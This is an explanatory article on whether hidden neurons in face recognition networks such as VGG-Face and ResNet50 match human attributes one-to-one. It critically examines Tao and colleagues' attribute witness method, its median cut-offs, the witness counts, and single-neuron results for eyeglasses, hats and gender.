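# Attribute witness neurons: do hidden units in deep networks match human concepts one-to-one?

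## Neurons, attributes and what a one-to-one match would mean

Attribute witness neurons are units in an artificial neural network whose output follows one property of the input that a person can name, such as eyeglasses or the shape of a nose. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, while looking for a way to detect photographs altered to fool a face recognition system. They reasoned that genuine recognition should rest on eyes, noses and mouths, so they searched a network for the neurons that correspond to these features. The question of whether such neurons exist is older than this application and applies to more than faces. A trained network might contain one unit, or one small group of units, for each concept that people use, or it might hold the same information in a form that doesn't divide into such units.

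### A face recognition network from the inside

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them by a formula and outputs a single number, its activation. In the notation of Tao and colleagues, a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons receives a list of activations $p$ and returns a new list,

$$f^l(p) = \langle f^l_1(p), \dots, f^l_m(p) \rangle,$$

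and the network is a chain of such functions, with a last step that turns the final list into probabilities. The formulas contain no term for eyeglasses. Training adjusts the numbers in them until the final answers come out right, and whatever a neuron in the middle comes to respond to is a by-product.

Tao and colleagues searched in a network called VGG-Face. In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained it on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and it reached 98.95% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark. It has almost 135 million adjustable numbers, according to Idiap's *VGG16* documentation. It has thirteen convolutional layers, with pooling layers (which shrink the image) between them, and then three fully connected layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, in which every neuron receives every number from the layer before. The output layer has one neuron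 per person, so its meaning is known in advance, as Diniz and Schwartz (2021) point out in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to the neurons in the hidden layers. The output layer is of little use outside the laboratory because it covers only the people in the training set. Users instead keep the 4,096 activations of fc7 as a face template, a list of numbers that represents a person and that they can compare with other templates.

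A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position in the image, and the grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel. VGG-Face's third pooling layer has 256 channels, each a 28 by 28 grid, which makes about 200,000 activations. Tao and colleagues list this layer as having 256 "neurons", so they must be counting channels. The difference matters because a channel can respond to a dark edge anywhere in the picture, while a single neuron in it responds to a dark edge at one place.

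### Why a face network might represent eyeglasses

Ideally, adding glasses to a face would not change the template that a face recognition network produces. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which every photograph of a person yields exactly the same template. If $f$ maps an image $x$ to its template and $t$ adds glasses to the image, then $f(t(x)) \approx f(x)$. The paper includes eyeglasses among its examples of attributes that vary between photographs of one person, which the network should therefore filter out.

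Real networks fall short of this. Leroy and colleagues examined five networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, using 1,965 people with about 30 pictures each. For a large majority of the attributes, the distance between two people's templates depended on whether they shared the attribute, although the networks were trained only on identity labels. The effect was strongest for attributes that stay constant across a person's photographs (the rank correlations between variability and effect ranged from −0.57 to −0.66). So an attribute affects the templates roughly to the extent that it helps to tell people apart.

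Eyeglasses are probably more useful for identifying people in a photograph collection than in life. Diniz and Schwartz could predict eyeglasses and hats very accurately from the hidden layers of a network trained to identify people. They attribute this to each person in the training set having favourite accessories, which the network uses as a cue. Results for hair offer some indirect support. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) reached about 80% accuracy in deciding whether two photographs show the same person, using only labels such as "bangs" and "gray hair" and not the images themselves. Their results for accessories (hats and earrings; they grouped eyeglasses with the eyes) do not support the explanation. Training a network to discard accessory information moved average accuracy from 84.66% to 84.74%, a negligible change, while discarding hair information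 lowered it to 84.04%.

Training a network to recognise identity can also weaken its information about attributes. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) found that the top layer of an identity-trained network was better than the lower layers at predicting gender and race, but relatively weak for hats and sunglasses. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that information about age, sex and head angle declined as two networks were trained. Eyeglasses could go either way, since they help identify a person who always wears them but make it harder to recognise someone who wears them only sometimes. It is therefore plausible that a network represents eyeglasses, but this has to be checked.

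### The claim as a biconditional

Suppose somebody finds a neuron and calls it the eyeglasses neuron. Taken strictly, the name implies that the neuron changes if and only if the eyeglasses change. Logicians call a statement of this form a biconditional. For any two images $x$ and $x'$, with $A$ for the attribute and $n$ for the neuron's activation,

$$A(x) \neq A(x') \iff |n(x) - n(x')| > \tau.$$

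The tolerance $\tau$ is needed because almost any alteration of the image shifts an activation slightly, so without it hardly any neuron could qualify. "Change" can mean either removal or replacement. Both are possible for glasses, but only replacement makes sense for a nose, so Tao and colleagues gave their test faces other people's noses. They argue that blanking out the nose would test for the presence of a nose, which should not be a basis for recognising anyone.

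Read from left to right, the biconditional requires sensitivity: when the attribute changes, the neuron changes. Read from right to left, it requires that whenever the neuron changes, the attribute has changed. That is hard to check directly, because one would have to start from an activation and work back to the images that could have produced it. Tao and colleagues use the logically equivalent contrapositive: when the attribute does not change, the neuron does not change either. This is specificity, and it is a severe demand, since everything else in the picture may vary in the meantime, including the lighting, the haircut and the person. (Their procedure tests one half by swapping an attribute within a photograph and the other by copying it into different photographs.)

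A neuron can be sensitive to an attribute without being specific to it, and vice versa. A neuron that responds to dark pixels around the eyes is sensitive to eyeglasses, since it changes when someone puts on black frames. It isn't specific to them, because heavy eyebrows or a shadow also change it. A neuron that outputs zero for every image is perfectly specific, since it never changes while the eyeglasses stay the same, but it is useless because it also doesn't change when they are added or removed.

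### What "one-to-one" leaves open

Tao and colleagues describe their result as "similar to one-to-one correspondence" between an attribute and a set of neurons. The phrase can mean at least three things: each attribute has a single neuron, each attribute has its own set of neurons, or no neuron belongs to more than one attribute. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) objected that "one-to-one" sometimes describes an injective function, which sends different attributes to different neurons but may leave other neurons without an attribute. The reviewer recommended "biconditional" for a relation between two statements and "bijection" for a mapping. A bijection would give every neuron in VGG-Face its own human concept, which is far more than the paper requires or shows. It reports fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer for any attribute.

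Any number of neurons can satisfy the strict biconditional for the same attribute, but no neuron can satisfy it for two attributes that can vary independently. If one neuron satisfied it for both the nose and the mouth, replacing only the nose in a photograph would require that neuron to change, because the nose did, and to stay the same, because the mouth did not. Yet Tao and colleagues say that the witness sets of different attributes may overlap, and in VGG-Face's first layer a single channel is a witness for the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. The tests they ran must therefore establish something weaker than the biconditional that motivates them. The likely reason is that they count a change as large or small relative to the other neurons in the layer.

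Two reviewers also wanted the word "causality" removed from the paper, whose submitted version used the terms "forward causality" and "backward causality". One wrote that there is no inherent causality, in the statistical sense, between an input and a neuron. This seems half right. If swapping the nose in a photograph makes an activation jump, the swap caused the jump, because the network computes its activations from the image alone. But the backward direction is not causal, because altering a neuron does not change the nose in the photograph. A causal link from image to neuron also doesn't show whether the neuron influences the name the network finally gives.

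### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Neuroscientists had much the same argument half a century earlier. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a lecture that Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. Lettvin described a fictional neurosurgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands the word "mother" but has lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmothers. Lettvin was mocking the idea, but the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar at about the same time, under the name "gnostic units". Barwich objects that the meaning of "grandmother cell" never settled, since it could be a cell for *my* grandmother or for *any* grandmother. An eyeglasses neuron raises the same difficulty, since it might respond to one style of frame or to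 eyewear in general.

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried, Christof Koch and their colleagues reported single neurons that seemed to respond to particular people. They had recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The best-known cell fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not for 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*, so it looked both sensitive and specific. Cells that fired for Oprah Winfrey's picture also fired for her written name, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, which is hard to explain by brightness or colour. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston cell also fired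 for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, so it was not fully specific, and that it was not fully sensitive either, because it did not fire for Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt.

Quian Quiroga himself rejects the grandmother cell. He argues that if each concept had only one neuron, an electrode would have almost no chance of finding it. His team started from an estimate that people distinguish about 20,000 concepts, and calculated that millions of cells encode each concept and that each cell helps encode dozens of concepts, many of them related. This makes the mapping many-to-many. The question is still disputed. Roy (2013) defends grandmother cells in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, and lists Barlow and Bowers as supporters and Plaut and McClelland as opponents. Quanta Magazine reports that concept cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which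 is too late for them to be what recognises it. This is relevant to artificial networks too, because it shows that a cell can match a concept very well and serve some other function.

Artificial networks also contain neurons that respond to several things, but these things often have no evident relation to each other. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that altering a polysemantic neuron's activation affect the network's behaviour with respect to each of its concepts.

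### Four views and three questions

Researchers have drawn four conclusions about how networks represent attributes. Tao and colleagues hold that small sets of neurons match them. Diniz and Schwartz find that a single neuron is almost enough for some attributes. A third view is that a network spreads each attribute over many neurons and uses each neuron for many attributes. This view has roots in work on distributed representation that Geoffrey Hinton and others published in 1986, and researchers now usually explain it by superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons. Others conclude that the neuron is the wrong unit and that researchers have to build a better one. *SCOUT* (2026) does this for face templates, using a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each template as a few active features and then searching those features for human concepts.

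These views can all be true of different attributes, or of different layers in one network. Their supporters disagree about how to measure a match, because a neuron that separates photographs with glasses from photographs without them may still fail the biconditional. They also disagree about whether the network uses the neurons that match. A third question is whether any test can distinguish attributes that overlap in the image or tend to occur together in the data. Tao and colleagues studied eyes, noses and mouths, which occupy separate parts of the face, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked them what would happen with eyeglasses and beards.

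## The case for small sets of neurons: how attribute witnesses are found

To find witnesses, Tao and colleagues replaced one part of a face in a photograph with the same part of somebody else's face, ran the original and the edited picture through VGG-Face, and noted which neurons changed. Then they kept that part, replaced the rest of the face, and noted which neurons did not change. They counted a neuron as a witness if it appeared on both lists.

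Earlier work on face networks often compared unedited photographs. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014), for instance, compares faces that have a given attribute with all the remaining faces, and reports that some neurons in a network called DeepID2+ become more active for faces with the attribute while others become less active. Groups like these usually differ in more than one way. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so a neuron that responds to men will look like a beard neuron. Editing a single photograph changes only the chosen part and keeps the person, pose and lighting the same.

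Tao and colleagues also criticized existing methods, including Network Dissection, which labels neurons by the objects in the image regions that activate them. These methods show that changing the image changes a neuron's activation, but not that the activation changes only when the attribute does. Tao and colleagues think this one-way reasoning selects too many neurons, including some that are related to an attribute but not essential to it. The second list is meant to remove the nonessential ones.

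### Preparing the photographs

The procedure starts with 10 photographs from VGG-Face's own dataset. The program dlib traces the outlines of the facial parts, and a person labels each outline as a left eye, a right eye, a nose or a mouth. Another neural network could have done the labelling, but Tao and colleagues worried that its errors would interfere with testing the basic idea. The labelled photographs can be reused for other networks, so this work is needed only once.

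Each of the 10 photographs then serves as a base image. For the substitution test, a program pastes other people's noses into the base face. For the preservation test, it pastes the base nose into other people's faces. The code that Tao and colleagues released applies these two operations to four attributes, making eight groups of edited pictures.

Tao and colleagues did not extract witnesses for eyeglasses, which are not among the four attributes. A NeurIPS reviewer used eyeglasses as the example when summarising the method, which may be why people associate the two. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test photographs showed people with eyeglasses or beards, and that they had no witnesses for either. The paper is therefore no evidence for or against an eyeglasses neuron. Extending the method to glasses would take more labelling by hand, which the same reviewer considered a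 major weakness. Pasting glasses from one photograph into another would also usually paste in the other person's eyes.

Tao and colleagues report that covering the nose with a black or white rectangle, instead of swapping it for another nose, does not work well. This may be partly because the rectangle's straight edges and flat colour are unlike anything in an ordinary portrait, so it would disturb many neurons for reasons unrelated to noses.

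Swapping has a weakness too, because in practice "the nose" is a patch of the picture that includes skin. Tao and colleagues list skin colour among the things that vary from one nose to the next. Suppose a neuron responds to the brightness of the middle of the face. Swapping in a paler nose changes its response, and moving the base nose to other faces leaves the response roughly the same, so the neuron would pass both tests without representing anything about the shape of a nose. The reviewer of Tao and colleagues' paper who brought up eyeglasses described a similar problem with beards. A heavier beard changes the colour of a region and so changes neurons there, although those neurons carry no information about what the beard is like. The reviewer thought this could happen to neurons that pass only one of the tests, but it seems that it could also happen to neurons that pass both.

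In the early layers the problem would be worse if the method looked at single neurons. A single neuron in an early layer depends on a small area of the picture. If that area lies entirely inside the nose, the neuron is a perfect witness whatever it detects, because nothing outside the nose can reach it. Tao and colleagues escape this because they count whole channels, as the previous section explained, and a channel covers the entire picture. (This section follows their usage and calls these channels neurons.)

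### The substitution test

For neuron $j$ in layer $l$, Tao and colleagues define the change under substitution as

$$\Delta f^l_{j,as} = |f^l_j(p) - f^l_j(p_{as})|.$$

Here $p$ denotes the activations from the layer below when the network processes the base image, and $p_{as}$ denotes those for the edited image ("as" is short for attribute substitution). The vertical bars discard the sign, so a neuron excited by a new nose counts the same as one inhibited by the same amount.

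The next step is to decide which changes are large. No absolute scale is available, because activations in one layer may be many times larger than in another. Tao and colleagues compare each neuron with the rest of its layer and keep those whose change exceeds the median, the value that divides the $m$ neurons of the layer into a lower and an upper half:

$$g^{i,l}_{as}(p) = \{\, f^l_j(p) \mid \Delta f^l_{j,as} > \mathrm{median}_{j \in [1,m]}(\Delta f^l_{j,as}) \,\}.$$

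This is the set of candidates for attribute $i$ in layer $l$. The method computes this set for each of the 10 photographs and takes a majority vote, so a neuron must presumably be a candidate in at least six.

The formulas leave several details open. They define the change for one edited picture, but the method pastes several noses into each base face. They give no rule for combining the results from these pictures, or for turning the changes across a channel's grid into a single number. A reviewer of Tao and colleagues' paper also pointed out that the attribute $i$ appears only on the left-hand side of the second formula; it affects the right-hand side only through the choice of edited picture. These gaps don't make the method unsound, but two people who implemented it from the formulas alone might well end up with different witnesses.

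### The preservation test and the contrapositive

A neuron that changes a lot when the nose changes might change just as much when anything else does. To check for this, Tao and colleagues need to know whether a change in the neuron implies a change in the attribute. They test the contrapositive, which says that if the attribute does not change, neither does the neuron. The two statements are logically equivalent because each is false only when the neuron changes and the attribute does not. The contrapositive is easy to test, since an experimenter can hold the nose constant, vary the rest of the face and watch the neuron.

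The preservation test does this. With $\Delta f^l_{j,ap}$ for the change in neuron $j$ between the base image and a different face that has the base nose, the neurons that pass are

$$g^{i,l}_{ap}(p) = \{\, f^l_j(p) \mid \Delta f^l_{j,ap} \leq \mathrm{median}_{j \in [1,m]}(\Delta f^l_{j,ap}) \,\}.$$

Passing this test alone means little, as Tao and colleagues recognise, since a neuron may stay still because it represents some other feature that also happened not to change. They therefore take the neurons that pass both tests in a layer, and pool the results from all $n$ layers:

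$$g^i = \bigcup_{l=1}^{n} \left( g^{i,l}_{as}(p) \cap g^{i,l}_{ap}(p) \right).$$

The logic is correct, but it applies to statements about all pairs of images, which a few dozen or a few hundred edited faces could refute but not establish. Almost any experiment has this limitation, and it isn't a serious objection by itself.

The cut-offs are a bigger problem. The contrapositive is equivalent to the original statement only if "changes" means the same thing in both, but here each test uses its own median as the cut-off. A witness is only known to react more than most neurons in its layer to a new nose, and less than most to a new face around the old nose. That is a weaker property than the biconditional.

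### An example with six neurons

Suppose that a layer has six neurons and that the attribute is the nose. The numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Change when the nose is swapped | Above the median (0.5)? | Change when only the nose is kept | At or below the median (0.35)? | Witness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | no | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | yes | 0.6 | no | no |
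| 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.5 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | no | no |

Neurons 1, 3 and 5 pass the substitution test, and neurons 1, 2 and 5 pass the preservation test. Only neurons 1 and 5 pass both, so they are the witnesses. The method rejects the other four, as its designers intended. Neuron 2 hardly responds to anything. Neuron 3 responds strongly to any edit, so the substitution test alone would have kept it. Neurons 4 and 6 respond mainly to the rest of the face.

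If all the preservation changes were ten times larger, they would be 1.0, 0.5, 6, 5, 2 and 7. Larger values are realistic because the preservation test replaces nearly the whole face, while the substitution test replaces only the nose. The median would rise to 3.5, and the formulas would still select neurons 1 and 5 as witnesses. But neuron 1 would change by 0.9 in the substitution test and 1.0 in the preservation test, and neuron 5 would change by 0.8 and 2. Both would react more to the rest of the face than to the nose, so it would be odd to call either of them a nose neuron.

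A relative cut-off also produces candidates whether or not any neuron represents the attribute. If the substitution changes in the table were a thousand times smaller, the largest would be 0.0009, but neurons 1, 3 and 5 would still be the candidates. Because the cut-off is the layer's own median, half of the layer passes the substitution test for any attribute (unless many neurons are tied), even in an untrained network with random weights. The intersection can still be empty, so the method doesn't guarantee witnesses, but finding some is weak evidence that the network represents the attribute.

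One could check how weak by running the method on something that is not an attribute, such as a patch of cheek. A reviewer of Tao and colleagues' paper made a similar suggestion, to vary the definition of an attribute by, for example, cutting the face into upper, middle and lower regions. If the middle third of the picture had as many witnesses as the nose, the claim that the method finds human concepts would be in serious doubt. The published paper includes no such comparison. It does report leaving out one attribute's witnesses at a time, but only to measure how well the attack detector works without them.

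### How many witnesses VGG-Face has

Tao and colleagues found between 0 and 19 witnesses per attribute in each layer of VGG-Face. Across all layers, the totals are 72 for the left eye, 58 for the right eye, 72 for the nose and 104 for the mouth, out of 13,888 neurons. Some channels are probably counted twice, because a pooling layer only shrinks the channels of the layer before it. Most of the witnesses are in the middle of the network. The highest count, 19, is for the mouth in conv4_1, a layer with 512 neurons.

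The fully connected layers have almost no witnesses. Of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, fc6 has a single witness, for the mouth, and fc7 has one each for the left eye, the nose and the mouth. The right eye has no witness in any of the last four layers. Tao and colleagues suggest that some layers lack witnesses because they fuse features instead of abstracting them. That might be true of fc6 and fc7, where every neuron combines the whole layer below. It is less convincing for conv1_2, pool1 and conv2_1, the layers with no witnesses for any attribute, because they are near the start of the network and the layers on either side of them have witnesses.

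These numbers are all much smaller than one would expect from the formulas. Each median cut keeps about half of a layer, so if the two cuts were independent, about a quarter of the layer would pass both. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, 128 neurons would pass in a layer of 512 and 1,024 would pass in fc7. The paper reports at most 19 and 1, respectively.

Part of the explanation must be that the two tests are not independent. Some neurons are more active than others and change more under any edit, so they pass the substitution test and fail the preservation test, like neuron 3 in the example. Less active neurons do the opposite, like neuron 2. If both tests ranked a layer's neurons in the same order, no neuron would pass both. This should matter most in the last layers, where every neuron depends on the whole face and any edit changes the active ones. That fits the near absence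 of witnesses in fc6 and fc7, and it is a simpler explanation than the idea that these layers combine features.

The vote also reduces the number of neurons selected. Suppose that a neuron has a one-in-four chance of passing both tests for each photograph, independently of the other photographs, and must pass for at least six of the 10. Its chance of selection is then about 2%, which gives about 10 neurons in a layer of 512. If neurons face a separate vote for each test, as a literal reading of the paper might suggest, about 14% survive, or 73 of 512, far more than Tao and colleagues found. The table compares their counts, averaged over the four attributes and the layers in each group, with a quarter of the layer and with the 2% estimate.

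| Layers | Neurons in each | Average witnesses found | A quarter of the layer | Expected by chance after a joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 to pool1 | 64 | 0.3 | 16 | 1.3 |
| conv2_1 to pool2 | 128 | 1.7 | 32 | 2.5 |
| conv3_1 to pool3 | 256 | 3.6 | 64 | 5 |
| conv4_1 to pool4 | 512 | 10.4 | 128 | 10 |
| conv5_1 to pool5 | 512 | 3.3 | 128 | 10 |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 | 0.5 | 1,024 | 81 |

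The average in the group of layers with the most witnesses is almost exactly what coin flips would produce, but that does not mean the witnesses are noise.

Some of the counts are well above chance. For example, conv3_3 has 15 mouth witnesses, where chance would give 5. The two eyes also share five of their witnesses in conv4_1, while two random draws of that size would share about 0.1. The results are therefore not purely random, though certain neurons may tend to pass these tests whatever the attribute. The small number of witnesses is still not evidence that the method is selective, since a vote among random lists would also leave only a few.

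A third possibility is that the program applies stricter cut-offs than the median. In the instructions published with their code, Tao and colleagues explain that the extraction runs layer by layer on the two kinds of edited image, but they give no thresholds. Checking whether the witnesses in the paper come from a median cut therefore requires examining the extraction program.

The counts also suggest that the witnesses are not very stable. Although pool3 contains the same 256 channels as conv3_3 at a lower resolution, the mouth drops from 15 witnesses to 7, and the nose rises from 1 to 3. The change in resolution alone therefore removed at least eight mouth witnesses and added at least two nose witnesses, probably because many channels are close to a cut-off.

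A reviewer asked Tao and colleagues how consistent the witnesses were across photographs and why they had used only 10. They answer in the paper that 10 were enough in practice. They call the witnesses "statistically significant", but report no significance test and don't say how often different photographs yielded the same neurons. A simple check would be to repeat the extraction with 10 other photographs and count how many of the same neurons reappear.

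### Predicting an attribute from its witnesses

To test whether the witnesses describe their attributes well, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier for each attribute that predicts whether a picture shows it from the activations of its witnesses in all layers. They trained it on 2,000 images from the VGG Face dataset, half with the attribute and half without, and tested it on 400 others from VGG Face and Labeled Faces in the Wild, again half with the attribute. For comparison, they trained a classifier on all 4,096 activations of fc7, the layer that provides the face template.

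| | Left eye | Right eye | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face, fc7 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.955 | 0.855 |
| VGG Face, witnesses | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, fc7 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, witnesses | 0.870 | 0.845 | 0.975 | 0.965 |

The witnesses do better in all eight comparisons. For the mouth on VGG Face, they reduce the error rate from 14.5% to 1% while using 104 numbers instead of 4,096. These results are the paper's best evidence that small sets of neurons match attributes, and it is impressive that 10 photographs were enough to find those sets.

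The advantage is smaller for unfamiliar people. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, which shows different individuals from the training images, the witnesses' average lead falls from 9.5 percentage points to 3.6. The fc7 classifier's average rises by one point on the new faces, so the drop isn't just because the new dataset is harder. Some of what the witness classifier learned must have been particular to VGG Face. The lead for the right eye is only one point. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test images per dataset, so that lead would amount to two photographs.

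The experiment also doesn't match the method it is supposed to validate. Tao and colleagues swapped noses to find neurons that distinguish one nose from another, but the classifier has to detect whether a nose is present. A neuron could be excellent at one task and useless at the other. A better matched experiment would use the nose witnesses to decide whether two pictures contain the same nose on different faces. The paper also doesn't describe how the researchers obtained the pictures without a nose. If they covered the nose or cut it out, a classifier could succeed by detecting traces of the editing.

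Comparing the witnesses with fc7 makes the result harder to interpret. The witnesses come from throughout the network, mostly its middle layers, whereas fc7 is near the end, where training has pushed the network to discard information that doesn't help with identity. Whether a mouth is visible may well be easier to read from any middle layer, even without selecting witnesses. The fc7 classifier also has 4,096 inputs and 2,000 training images, so it can easily overfit, while a classifier with about a hundred inputs is less prone to this.

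A control could settle both points by training the same classifier on many random sets of 104 neurons, each with the same number from each layer as the mouth witnesses. If the random sets reached 0.80, the witnesses would be special, but if they reached 0.98, the experiment would show only that the middle layers of VGG-Face contain plenty of information about mouths. Tao and colleagues report no such control. There is some reason to think that random sets would do fairly well. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) found that, in the top layer of another face network, groups of units predicted attributes accurately where individual units did not, and that the same units coded identity, gender and viewpoint. When information is spread out like this, it can be recovered from many different groups of units.

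A reviewer of Tao and colleagues suggested a related comparison, adding the accuracy of neurons that pass only the substitution test, or only the preservation test, to the results above. The published version does not include it. It instead supports combining the tests with results from the attack detector, which raised false alarms on 9.91% of genuine photographs when it used both tests, 20.41% with substitution alone and 30.61% with preservation alone. But a single test selects far more neurons, and Tao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to this. Randomly selecting an equally small set of neurons might also have reduced the false alarms. The detector's results are also uncertain evidence, since Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce its reported detection rates with the default settings.

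Even a successful random control would not explain why an attribute should need a set of neurons. In the face network that Diniz and Schwartz studied, the best single neuron predicted an attribute, on average, less than six percentage points worse than an entire layer did. Most of the 104 mouth witnesses may therefore duplicate information that a few of them already carry.

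## The case for single neurons: eyeglasses, hats and gender in a face network

The clearest evidence that one neuron can encode an attribute concerns eyeglasses, which Tao and colleagues did not test. Diniz and Schwartz trained networks to tell people apart, without any attribute labels, and found that a single neuron could detect eyeglasses in new photographs with 96.1% accuracy. One neuron did about as well for hats (96.3%) and gender (96.2%).

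Researchers often pick a neuron, look at the pictures that activate it and guess what it represents. Diniz and Schwartz distrusted this approach because people can find meaning even in the pictures that activate a random mixture of neurons. They started from an attribute instead and searched the network for neurons that predict it.

### How they found the neurons

The researchers trained ResNet50, a standard image network with about 50 layers, six times from different random starting points. The training photographs came from VGGFace2 and were labelled only by identity. The researchers used the 40 attribute labels from CelebA. For each attribute, they fitted their classifiers on 2,048 faces and checked them on 6,144, half with the attribute and half without.

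Unlike Tao and colleagues' witnesses, a neuron here is a single cell in a channel's grid. Diniz and Schwartz tested whole channels separately.

A layer can produce more than 800,000 activations for each photograph, far too many for a classifier with only 2,048 faces to learn from. The researchers therefore compressed each layer with partial least squares, a method that Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, recommend for data with many more variables than samples. Let $X$ be a table with one row per photograph and one column per neuron, and let $y$ be the list of labels, with the averages subtracted from both. The first step is

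$$w_1 = \frac{X^\top y}{\lVert X^\top y \rVert}, \qquad t_1 = X w_1.$$

The weights $w_1$ reflect how each neuron's activity varies with the label. They are positive for neurons that are usually more active for faces with glasses and negative for those that are usually less active. The weighted sum $t_1$ gives each photograph a single number. The method subtracts from $X$ and $y$ whatever $t_1$ explains, then repeats the calculation on the remainder. Diniz and Schwartz did this until they had eight numbers per photograph, and gave these to a simple classifier that fits one bell curve to the faces with the attribute and another to the faces without it, then assigns each new face to the more probable group.

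The same weights show which neurons matter. The score for neuron $j$, called variable importance in projection, is

$$\mathrm{VIP}(j) = \sqrt{\, m \, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} SS_i \, \left( w_{ij} / \lVert w_i \rVert \right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} SS_i} \,}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $k$ is the number of compressed values (eight), $w_{ij}$ is the neuron's weight in the $i$-th value, and $SS_i$ measures how much of the label that value explains. Diniz and Schwartz's printed formula doesn't square the weight, which must be a slip, since weights can be negative. Mendez and colleagues do square it. The squared scores always average 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, every neuron would score 1 if all contributed equally, but if only one contributed, it would score about 32 and the others 0.

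Diniz and Schwartz tested whether the score identifies neurons that are useful for predicting gender. They took 50 neurons from each layer, spread over the range of scores, and gave the classifier one neuron at a time. Neurons with higher scores gave better predictions, and such neurons were very rare. The researchers conclude that a few neurons hold most of the information about an attribute. These neurons may not hold different pieces of that information, though, because neighbouring cells in one channel could all score highly for the same reason.

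For the final comparison, the researchers took the eight highest-scoring neurons in each layer, or roughly 400 per network. They chose the one that did best on the validation photographs and measured its accuracy on separate test photographs, so the reported figures do not just reflect a neuron that scored well by chance.

### Strong and weak attributes

The table compares the best neuron with the best channel, the best whole layer and a network that Diniz and Schwartz fine-tuned on the attribute labels. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on CelebA's test photographs.

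| Attribute | Best neuron | Best channel | Best layer | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 96.3 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Male | 96.2 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Lipstick | 89.6 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Smiling | 83.4 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| High cheekbones | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Narrow eyes | 75.2 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 85.6 |
| Pointy nose | 65.3 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
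| Brown hair | 64.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Necklace | 54.7 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 86.2 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

The eyeglasses result is impressive for a neuron that nobody trained to detect them. Still, the differences at the top of the scale are larger than they look. The best neuron is wrong for 3.9% of the photographs, the best layer for 1.7% and the fine-tuned network for 0.5%, so the neuron makes almost eight times as many mistakes as a network trained for the task. (Only 6.5% of CelebA's photographs show eyeglasses, according to *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024), so if the test photographs have the same mix, always answering "no" would score 93.5%.)

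An older result suggests that the strong cases are real. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* reports that the best single neuron in DeepID2+ reached about 97% accuracy for some attributes, on photographs of people who were not in the training data. The figure weights faces with and without the attribute equally, so an attribute's rarity could not inflate it. Single features from an older, hand-designed method of describing image texture did far worse.

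The weak cases are harder to interpret because some may be due to unreliable labels, and no neuron can match a concept that people apply at random. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label the same 1,000 faces independently. The two disagreed about eyeglasses in only three photographs, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about hats in 14 photographs, gender in 23 and pointy noses in 490, about as many as coin flips would produce.

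People mostly agree on whether they can see a necklace, but Wu and colleagues found that 55.8% of the photographs that CelebA labels as showing one show none after cropping to the face. They suspect that the original labellers saw the full pictures. A face network might therefore have little chance of learning about necklaces, so the 54.7% figure is weak evidence about whether a single neuron could represent one.

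High cheekbones are an odd exception. The two annotators disagreed on 512 of the 1,000 faces, yet one neuron predicts CelebA's labels with 78.8% accuracy. The original labellers must have followed some pattern, and one possibility is that they marked faces whose cheeks were raised by a smile. If so, the "cheekbone neuron" is a smile neuron. A classifier's accuracy only measures agreement with the labels, even if they record something other than the named attribute.

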